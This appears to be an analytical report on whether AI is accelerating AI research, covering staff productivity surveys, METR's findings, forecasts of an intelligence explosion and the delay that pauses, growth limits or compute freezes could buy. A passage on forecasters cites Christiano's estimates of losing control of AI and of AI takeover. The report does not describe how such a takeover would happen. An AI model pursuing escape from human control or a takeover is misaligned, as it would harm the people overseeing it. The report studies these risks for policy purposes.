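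Producing eight times as much code does not make researchers eight times as productive, but Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and the other half is no faster. If the two halves can partly replace each other, as in the middle case (σ = 1) for labour and computing power, eight times the code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

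That result depends on the assumption about replacement. If every finding needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of findings, and the amount of code would double with it. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible unless people had started writing more code for each finding, which they probably have. One objection in the discussion of Kwa's note is that a team can use faster coding to test more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also reject his assumptions. The code figures show a large change in how Anthropic works, but they are weak evidence of how much faster it makes discoveries.

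The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal use of coding models has a similar weakness. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, with very different consequences for research. It also measures how much compute OpenAI devotes to AI help, not how much its research benefits. The number of experiments per researcher at the company, which rose only 1.6-fold, is a better guide to results.

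### What staff say about their own productivity

In October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. These answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

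Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned the fourfold figure from Anthropic's spring survey. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

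People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

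That trial used AI from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current models help a researcher. METR repeated it later that year. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

By then the experiment had started to become unreliable. METR (2026) found that some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. If people avoid the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial will underestimate AI's benefit. Controlled trials may therefore give estimates that are too low, while estimates from self-reports, which are much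 higher, are probably too high.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also cited a staff survey, in this case to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said the report's evidence was inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how heavily the report relied on evidence the public could not see. The same doubts about staff surveys apply when they point towards rapid acceleration.

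### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals fits rather well with a doubled pace for the company. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which combines training compute and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

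Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she thinks that after several months of faster progress, AI must be making researchers about ten times as fast to keep up the pace.

The same assumptions can be used to estimate how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. The table leaves out the last step, which adjusts for easier ideas being used up and would lower every figure.

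| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall pace if algorithms supplied half of past progress | Overall pace if they supplied two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 2.6 |

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That would require a speed-up of roughly five to seven times, which is well below the October polls but far above the 1.6 times that outsiders estimated in the spring. Either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, or METR's central estimates are too high.

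The match between Cotra's tenfold figure and the polls depends on a guess that labour and experiments matter equally, which weakens the support it provides. If doubling labour improved algorithms by only about 23% instead of 41%, the required speed-up would be 14 to 24 times, more than the staff report.

### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

METR found only that progress was faster in one period than in the one before. Anthropic's staff, chips and other outside inputs were growing throughout, so the finding does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

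Even a lasting doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase. One year of data with such wide error ranges is too little to show whether the index is now rising at a faster but constant rate or still accelerating.

Feedback below the threshold can also double the pace of algorithmic progress. The long-run multiplier in the Jones equation is 1/(1 − product), so a product of 0.5 is enough. If algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as the first step of Cotra's calculation implies, the product is between 0.6 and 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a similar figure, 0.56, when applied to Anthropic's spring survey.

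This calculation could understate the feedback, because it describes the long-run pace of growth, which Anthropic may not have reached yet. If AI's help with research has been growing quickly, the current pace reflects earlier months when the feedback was weaker.

Cotra gives another reason not to dismiss the doubling as a single step. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so unless staff and chips grow faster than before, AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. If the pace stayed doubled for several years, that would suggest AI's help had kept growing. But below the threshold, AI's help can keep growing only because people keep adding staff and chips to the research that improves AI.

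The polls weakly suggest that the acceleration could be self-sustaining, which would require research productivity to rise by more than about 15% per ECI point. The gain would exceed that threshold if productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, and the two were less than about 4.5 points apart. The polls were emoji votes, so they cannot establish this. METR nevertheless sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration, because it found no strong diminishing returns.

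A regulator would see the difference only once the outside inputs, staff and computing power, stopped growing. If the product were between 0.5 and 0.67, Anthropic's progress would then slow over time, even if AI had doubled its pace beforehand. If the product were above 1, progress would keep speeding up until something else limited it.

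## What forecasters expect and how their forecasts have fared

As long as AI companies keep adding staff and chips, regulators have to rely on forecasts of whether progress would speed up without that growth. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters gave substantial odds that AI would take over AI research in 2027 or soon after. Other researchers expect AI models to keep improving quickly but think the effects on work and the economy will take decades.

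### How to forecast an acceleration

Forecasters usually extend a past trend to some milestone, then choose an earlier date to account for AI helping researchers along the way. One common milestone is the Automated Coder, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach this milestone.

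The forecast date for automated coding depends heavily on how much AI is assumed to help. Suppose the time horizon starts at five hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the first doubling takes six months. Suppose also that AI can automate coding once the horizon reaches ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which is twelve doublings away.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Years to the milestone | Years if the true starting point is 32 times lower |
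| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% shorter | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 5% shorter | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| The same | 6 | 8.5 |
| 10% longer | 10.7 | 20.3 |

The milestone arrives in mid-2029 in the top row and in mid-2036 in the bottom row. But after two doublings, about a year in, the two curves are only five weeks apart, which is too close to tell them apart from benchmark scores.

The last column adjusts for real work being messier than benchmarks, using roughly the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark extrapolations and OpenAI's internal results. If doublings take a constant six months, a gap of about that size delays the milestone by two and a half years. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the delay is only seven months. Evidence that current models are worse than they look should therefore change the forecasts of people who expect a steady trend much more than those of people who already expect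 acceleration.

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. According to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes another method, which forecasts from first principles rather than from trends. It considers factors such as the computing power of the human brain, the data available in each field and the cost of checking whether an AI has done a task well. Economists often prefer to extrapolate from trends instead.

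### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, within months of each other in 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought this path the most likely one, but the date by which they gave even odds of reaching these milestones was later.

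Kokotajlo has since revised his forecast several times. Early in 2026, his median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Three months later, he had moved it to mid-2028. The group's August update moved its dates slightly earlier again. In November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

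In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research entirely arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) had estimated in *Automating AI Research* at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

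Paul Christiano's forecast attracted the most attention. He helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thought the chance of losing control of AI within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies went at full speed without precautions. He compared the chance of an AI takeover over a longer period, on the fastest possible path, to a coin flip.

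Christiano said he changed his view that autumn mainly because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's report. These are reasons to expect fast progress, but the figure of one in three can't be derived from them. In a lecture published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could be used to calculate takeover risk, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

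Several of these forecasts also changed at the same time and for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's heavily redacted report was new to all the forecasters, and the people reacting to it know each other well. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and Cotra, who also warned of very rapid progress, are married. Even within this group, most think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

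### Fast capability with slow effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that capability will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They expect the pace of social change to depend mostly on people and organisations. Even if AI discovered drugs far faster, for example, each drug would still need clinical trials that take years. They think this delay should prompt discussion of how to speed up trials, rather than end the argument about what AI can do.

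In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that they expected AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguished between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage moves at its own pace, and adoption usually takes longest, as it did with electricity.

Narayanan applies similar reasoning to work inside AI companies. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in research. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, which leaves them with the work between tasks that is essential but hard to write down. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has,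 by most measures, slowed. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

The evidence on open-ended research gives this view some support. Kapoor and colleagues, who had AI agents write research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected, see a "growing chasm" between work that is easy to check and work that is not. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a similar split. He thinks AI models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, which will make experiments much easier without making the resulting models very different in nature.

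But slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back an AI company's own research, because the company can adopt its tools as soon as they work. Narayanan accepts a related limit in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. So he and Christiano disagree partly about whether a discontinuity will happen, and only partly about what would follow.

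### Hanson's argument for linear effects

The economist Robin Hanson has a mathematical reason to expect gradual effects. In Overcoming Bias' *Lognormal Jobs*, he supposes that a computer needs a certain amount of computing power to replace people in each kind of job, and that these amounts are spread very widely. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, then

share of jobs automated = Φ((log C − μ)/s)

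Here C is the available computing power, μ is the average of the logarithms, s is their spread, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When C grows exponentially, log C rises by the same amount each year. In the middle of the curve, each of these increases automates a roughly equal share of jobs, so the total share automated grows only linearly.

How gradual this is depends on s. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every five years. If s is four factors of ten, automation takes 40 years to go from 16% of jobs to 84%. If s is one factor of ten, it takes ten years. One reader of Overcoming Bias thought a narrow spread quite possible, because seeing and moving already use a large part of the human brain, so many jobs may need similar amounts of computing power. Most of the automation could then happen within about a decade. Hanson acknowledged that jobs might cluster, which would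 make automation come in bursts and lulls.

The curve also steepens at the start. With the wide spread, automation rises from 2% of jobs to 7%, 16% and 31% over three decades. Econlib (2011) raised this objection to Hanson, pointing out that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while. Super-exponential growth is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument because it bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, so automation would speed up even if the spread of jobs were as wide as he supposes.

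Hanson doubts that METR's doubling is a real acceleration, but in November 2026 he added an argument that does not depend on the shape of growth. Even if AI made enormous gains in mathematics and coding, he writes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), it would take decades to spread through most of the economy, because skill in those fields would not make it learn other jobs much faster. Similarly, he argues, a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice.

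As evidence, Hanson points out that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. A reader replied that companies had had useful coding agents for about a year at most, and had not yet been through an annual round of pay reviews and hiring plans with them. Neither the pay data nor the reply settles how fast AI can learn new fields, which Hanson's argument depends on.

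### When forecasts were too fast

The *AI 2027* forecast seemed to get early confirmation in April 2025, when Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that OpenAI's newest models were on the scenario's accelerating curve instead of METR's seven-month trend. By August, GPT-5's 80% time horizon had fallen below that curve. Redwood Research (2025) responded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by lowering its odds of early automation. Progress that year had not been unusually fast, so full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to require a large breakthrough.

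The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far depends on the measure. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Zvi also puts METR's finding about the pace of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks that AI can complete was too high by a factor of more than 100.

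### When forecasts were too slow

Cautious forecasters have made larger errors than optimistic ones, at least on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

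| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
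| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. He says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends.

Cotra made a similar compromise. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and she added some time in case the recent trend was faster. By February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half her figure. In a correction on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She warned that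 METR might be unable to measure a horizon that long. The new guess is hard to score because METR's existing tasks could not do so.

Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would flatten. The next model released was well above their forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay also gives older examples of mistaken forecasts, including years of official predictions that the growth of solar power was about to slow. Some technologies do level off, and the air speed record, for example, stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But engineers could explain that limit from the way the engines worked, while a bend in a fitted curve doesn't explain why growth would slow.

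### How far to trust either kind

For programming and mathematics over the next year or so, the record supports extending the recent fast trend rather than expecting a return to the long-run average or a plateau. It is weaker evidence about other work, because most questions in Todd's comparison concern tasks that a computer can check. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none. That fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues, but two years is too short to confirm a forecast that covers decades.

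The failure of cautious forecasts does not show that the boldest ones are right about 2027. A steady four-month doubling would also have beaten most of the predictions in the table. Forecasts of an explosion differ in claiming that doublings will keep getting shorter, and most of the consequences of that claim lie in the future. Naam, who thinks the feedback is far too weak for an explosion, concedes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

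A regulator should put little weight on any single predicted year. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about a year and a half within three months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, still concludes that a plan is bad unless it can work whether the decisive events come by the end of 2027 or later.

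## How much time a restriction can buy

Nobody knows when AI might take over AI research, but we can work out how long a given restriction would delay it. The delay depends on what the restriction does. A one-off pause halts progress for a fixed period. A limit on the growth rate lets models improve, but more slowly. A freeze on one input, such as training compute, holds it constant while the others keep growing. A ceiling lets capability rise only to a chosen level until regulators are satisfied that going further is safe.

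The examples in this section are illustrations, not forecasts. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that AI's time horizon doubles every four months and that everyone obeys the rules.

### Pauses, slower growth and ceilings

If growth resumes unchanged after a six-month pause, every later level of capability arrives six months late. Halving the growth rate instead causes a delay that keeps getting longer. A hundredfold rise in the time horizon takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 27 months if the doubling time is four months and about 53 months if it is eight.

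| Rise in the time horizon | No restriction | Six-month pause | Growth rate halved | Five-year ceiling at ten times today's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 13 months | 19 | 27 | 13 |
| 100 times | 27 months | 33 | 53 | 87 |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 46 | 80 | 100 |

Halving the growth rate delays a hundredfold rise by 26 months, but only if the limit stays in force for more than four years. If governments dropped it after one year, they would gain six months, the same as from the pause.

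A growth limit also has to be lower than the growth that would happen without it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China agree on a plan that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, notes that the plan lets the production of robots and computing power grow fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the limit would have no effect on chips today. It is meant for the 2030s, when robots might build factories much faster than people do.

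Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international halt to dangerous AI advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Their plan also includes a ceiling on AI capability, roughly at the level of the best human experts. The halt has no fixed end date, so the time it gains depends on how long governments keep it in force.

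### Why acceleration favours acting early

Some restrictions delay progress without stopping it. A tax that doubled the price of chips, for example, would halve the computing power that a fixed budget buys. If growth is exponential, halving the level reached delays progress by one doubling time, which is four months here, whether the halving happens this year or in five years.

When improvement accelerates, the time a restriction gains depends heavily on when it takes effect. Under the equation dx/dt = 0.5·x² per year, x takes two years to rise from 0.5 to 1, but only three months to rise from 4 to 8. A restriction that halves x therefore gains two years at x = 1 and three months at x = 8.

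| Level when the restriction begins | Time left before the formula reaches infinity | Gained by halving the level | Gained by a six-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |

Permanently halving the pace of improvement gains as much time as halving the capability level, because either one doubles the time left. Unlike these, a complete stop gains as much time as it lasts, no matter when it begins. But a legislature that starts work at x = 8 and needs six months to pass a law would finish three months too late.

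Slowing down earlier delays progress more, even without acceleration. A hundredfold rise in the time horizon takes 53 months if the growth rate is halved from the start, but only 40 if it is halved after the first tenfold rise.

Early restraint may also be easier to agree on. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that the economic reasons not to pause get stronger as AI becomes more useful. It concedes that job losses could turn public opinion towards a pause, perhaps enough to make a later one easier. The arithmetic doesn't resolve that question, but it does show that waiting for proof of acceleration uses up much of the time a partial restriction could have gained.

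### Freezing training compute

Freezing training compute would leave algorithms free to improve. Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and a freeze cuts this to threefold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal multiples, the share of growth that remains is

ln 3 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 42%

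If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, each doubling of the time horizon would take about nine and a half months instead of four. A hundredfold rise would take a little over five years instead of 27 months.

Regulators could also set a cap below the size of today's largest training runs. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10^26 that *AI 2040* takes as the present scale. Under that cap, developers would need about four years to get back to today's capability if efficiency kept tripling every year, or two years if it grew tenfold a year.

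### Whether progress fades or picks up again

The 42% figure applies only to the start of a freeze. After that, algorithmic progress depends on the feedback strength with computing power held fixed. It fades if that strength is below 1 and speeds up again if it is above 1.

The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow if a freeze covered researchers and all computing power, including chips for experiments. In each case with a freeze, the first doubling of efficiency takes 7.6 months, a rate that would triple efficiency in a year if it held.

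| Gain in effective compute | No freeze, steady growth | Freeze, feedback 0.8 | Freeze, feedback 1 | Freeze, feedback 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| about 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 12.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| about a million times | 5.3 years | 64 | 12.6 | 4.6 |

With a feedback strength of 0.8, a freeze on every chip delays a thousandfold gain by ten years. At 1.2, it delays the same gain by one year, and a millionfold gain arrives sooner than it would have on today's steady trend. The freeze would still cause some delay in that case, because progress without it would have accelerated too.

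Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is below the threshold in mid-2026, which makes it more likely that the acceleration would fade. A freeze would also break the loop in which better models earn money that buys more chips, leaving only the software feedback. But they think this feedback is getting stronger, so a freeze in 2029 might have quite different results from one in 2026.

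*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts that a freeze would have an even larger effect. It assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. In its model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so freezing all computing power eventually stops progress.

They used the model to estimate what would happen if OpenAI's computing power grew as the company had projected, with a slowdown from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. That delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts further behind and has more growth left when the slowdown begins. The dates themselves are probably too late because the forecast extends METR's old seven-month doubling trend.

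The model assumes there is no software-only acceleration, so it can't be evidence against one. To test another part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose by a roughly constant percentage for each 1% of extra training compute. They do not consider this result decisive, because there were only two families and the gains seemed to level off in the largest language models.

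Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, notes that AI capability had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that the most likely reason is better training data. If so, limiting only training runs could leave a major source of progress unrestricted.

### How reliable the growth rates are

The threefold figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning models. The table shows the effect of a freeze under this and other published estimates. The calculations again use training compute growth of 4.5-fold a year before the freeze and an unchanged rate of algorithmic progress after it.

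| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of growth left after a freeze | Time for a hundredfold rise in the time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times | 24% | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 42% | 5.2 years |
| 10 times | 60% | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 73% | 3.0 years |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held fixed. Tenfold is Anson Ho's personal best guess for all of training, from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest figure is the top of a range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability, so it is a better guide to how fast followers can copy the leaders than to how fast the leaders advance.

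The compute figure is more certain. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would change the 42% to 41%. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows. If growth in training compute were going to slow to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a freeze would leave 55% of the growth that would otherwise have happened, so it would buy less time.

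There is also reason to think a freeze would work better than the 42% suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important advances save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In runs of 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much compute as the design it replaced. At 10^17 FLOP, it needed about 1/28 as much. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas therefore came from a few old ones, which saved more compute as companies built bigger models.

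Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. At that slower pace, a freeze on compute would leave about a quarter of the growth in effective compute. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't repeat.

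But the experiments behind these figures used at most 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of a leading training run today. A freeze at 10^26 might leave researchers with many untried ideas that work at that scale. Forethought therefore accepts that the finding could imply either faster or slower progress in future. It is more confident about the effect of the opposite policy, slowing algorithmic research while training runs keep growing. Larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice, because even a clumsy version of a good idea shows a large gain.

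### Whether progress catches up after a pause

A pause delays AI progress by less than its own length if chips and ideas accumulate during it and companies use them all at once afterwards. This is called overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates it with a five-year ban on better AI. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, companies can train much larger models, and capability rises quickly towards its old trend.

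*Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme outcomes of a six-month pause. Progress could resume at its old rate, making the six-month delay permanent, or catch up completely, leaving no delay. According to the post, the outcome will probably be somewhere in between. For example, if chips accumulate during the pause but algorithmic research stops, companies recover all the lost growth in compute but stay six months behind on algorithms. At the growth rates used for the compute freeze, the lasting delay is about two and a half months.

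Estimates differ on how much compute would accumulate during a pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* supposed that three new generations of chips would arrive during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. Epoch AI's measurements suggest a much smaller effect, since performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which comes to 3.3-fold over three years. Buying more chips could matter more, but that depends on whether companies would keep expanding their data centres when they couldn't train better models.

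There is little historical support for the worry. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases and found none. A commenter on that post suggested warships, since treaties limited their numbers between the world wars. Tonnage figures seemed to show a rebound for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. But AI may be a special case. A comment on AI Impacts points out that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not AI companies pause.

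*Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes the more basic reply that the direct effect of a pause is delay, and that people too readily assume the rebound, a side effect, is larger. Even if progress catches up completely, no level of capability arrives earlier than it would have without the pause, though capability rises faster during the catch-up. To make up for a six-month pause within the next six months, the time horizon would have to grow eightfold instead of 2.8-fold. Overhang makes a pause harmful only if that faster rise does more damage than the extra months beforehand do good.

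That could happen if AI research were already automated when the pause ended. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026) raises this objection to *AI 2040*, in which software stops improving around 2030 while total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

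These last figures are hard to believe, because more chips can't always shorten training runs or experiments. But a faster explosion is plausible, and more companies and countries would be able to start one. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. The added danger is small if a fast explosion was coming anyway, but if a shortage of chips would have prevented one, the plan could cause the explosion it was designed to avoid.

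Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later if they need them but would find it very hard to destroy very expensive data centres. However, better software can leak to secret projects, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small ones that don't. If overhang is the main worry, it is an argument for restricting chips as well as software, and only a weak argument against restraint.

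### What the extra time is for

Delay reduces risk only if people use it to make AI safer or society better prepared, and if that work doesn't slow down as much as AI does. Suppose the safeguards for some dangerous level of capability need four years of research, and AI will reach that level in 27 months. The safeguards will be 21 months late. Halving AI's growth rate gives researchers 53 months, which is enough. But if safety research also slows to half speed because it depends on better models, it will take eight years, and the safeguards will be 43 months late.

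*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that early research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, achieved little because researchers had no capable models to test ideas on. It predicts that during a pause, progress would stall and researchers would come to accept plausible but false theories. This is a better argument against stopping all AI research than against limiting the next generation of models, because under such a limit safety researchers could keep experimenting on existing models.

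If the most useful safety research requires models close to the dangerous level, a ceiling just below that level is worth more than an earlier pause. At the current pace, models go from half the dangerous time horizon to all of it in only four months. A ceiling at the halfway point would let researchers work with such models for as long as it lasted. Legislatures, courts and labour markets, by contrast, would benefit from almost any extra year, including one gained early. Cunningham and colleagues expect institutions to fall behind if capability accelerates, and moving workers to new jobs may cost more when change is faster.

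In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that a long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow. The best delay in his models is therefore often months or a few years.

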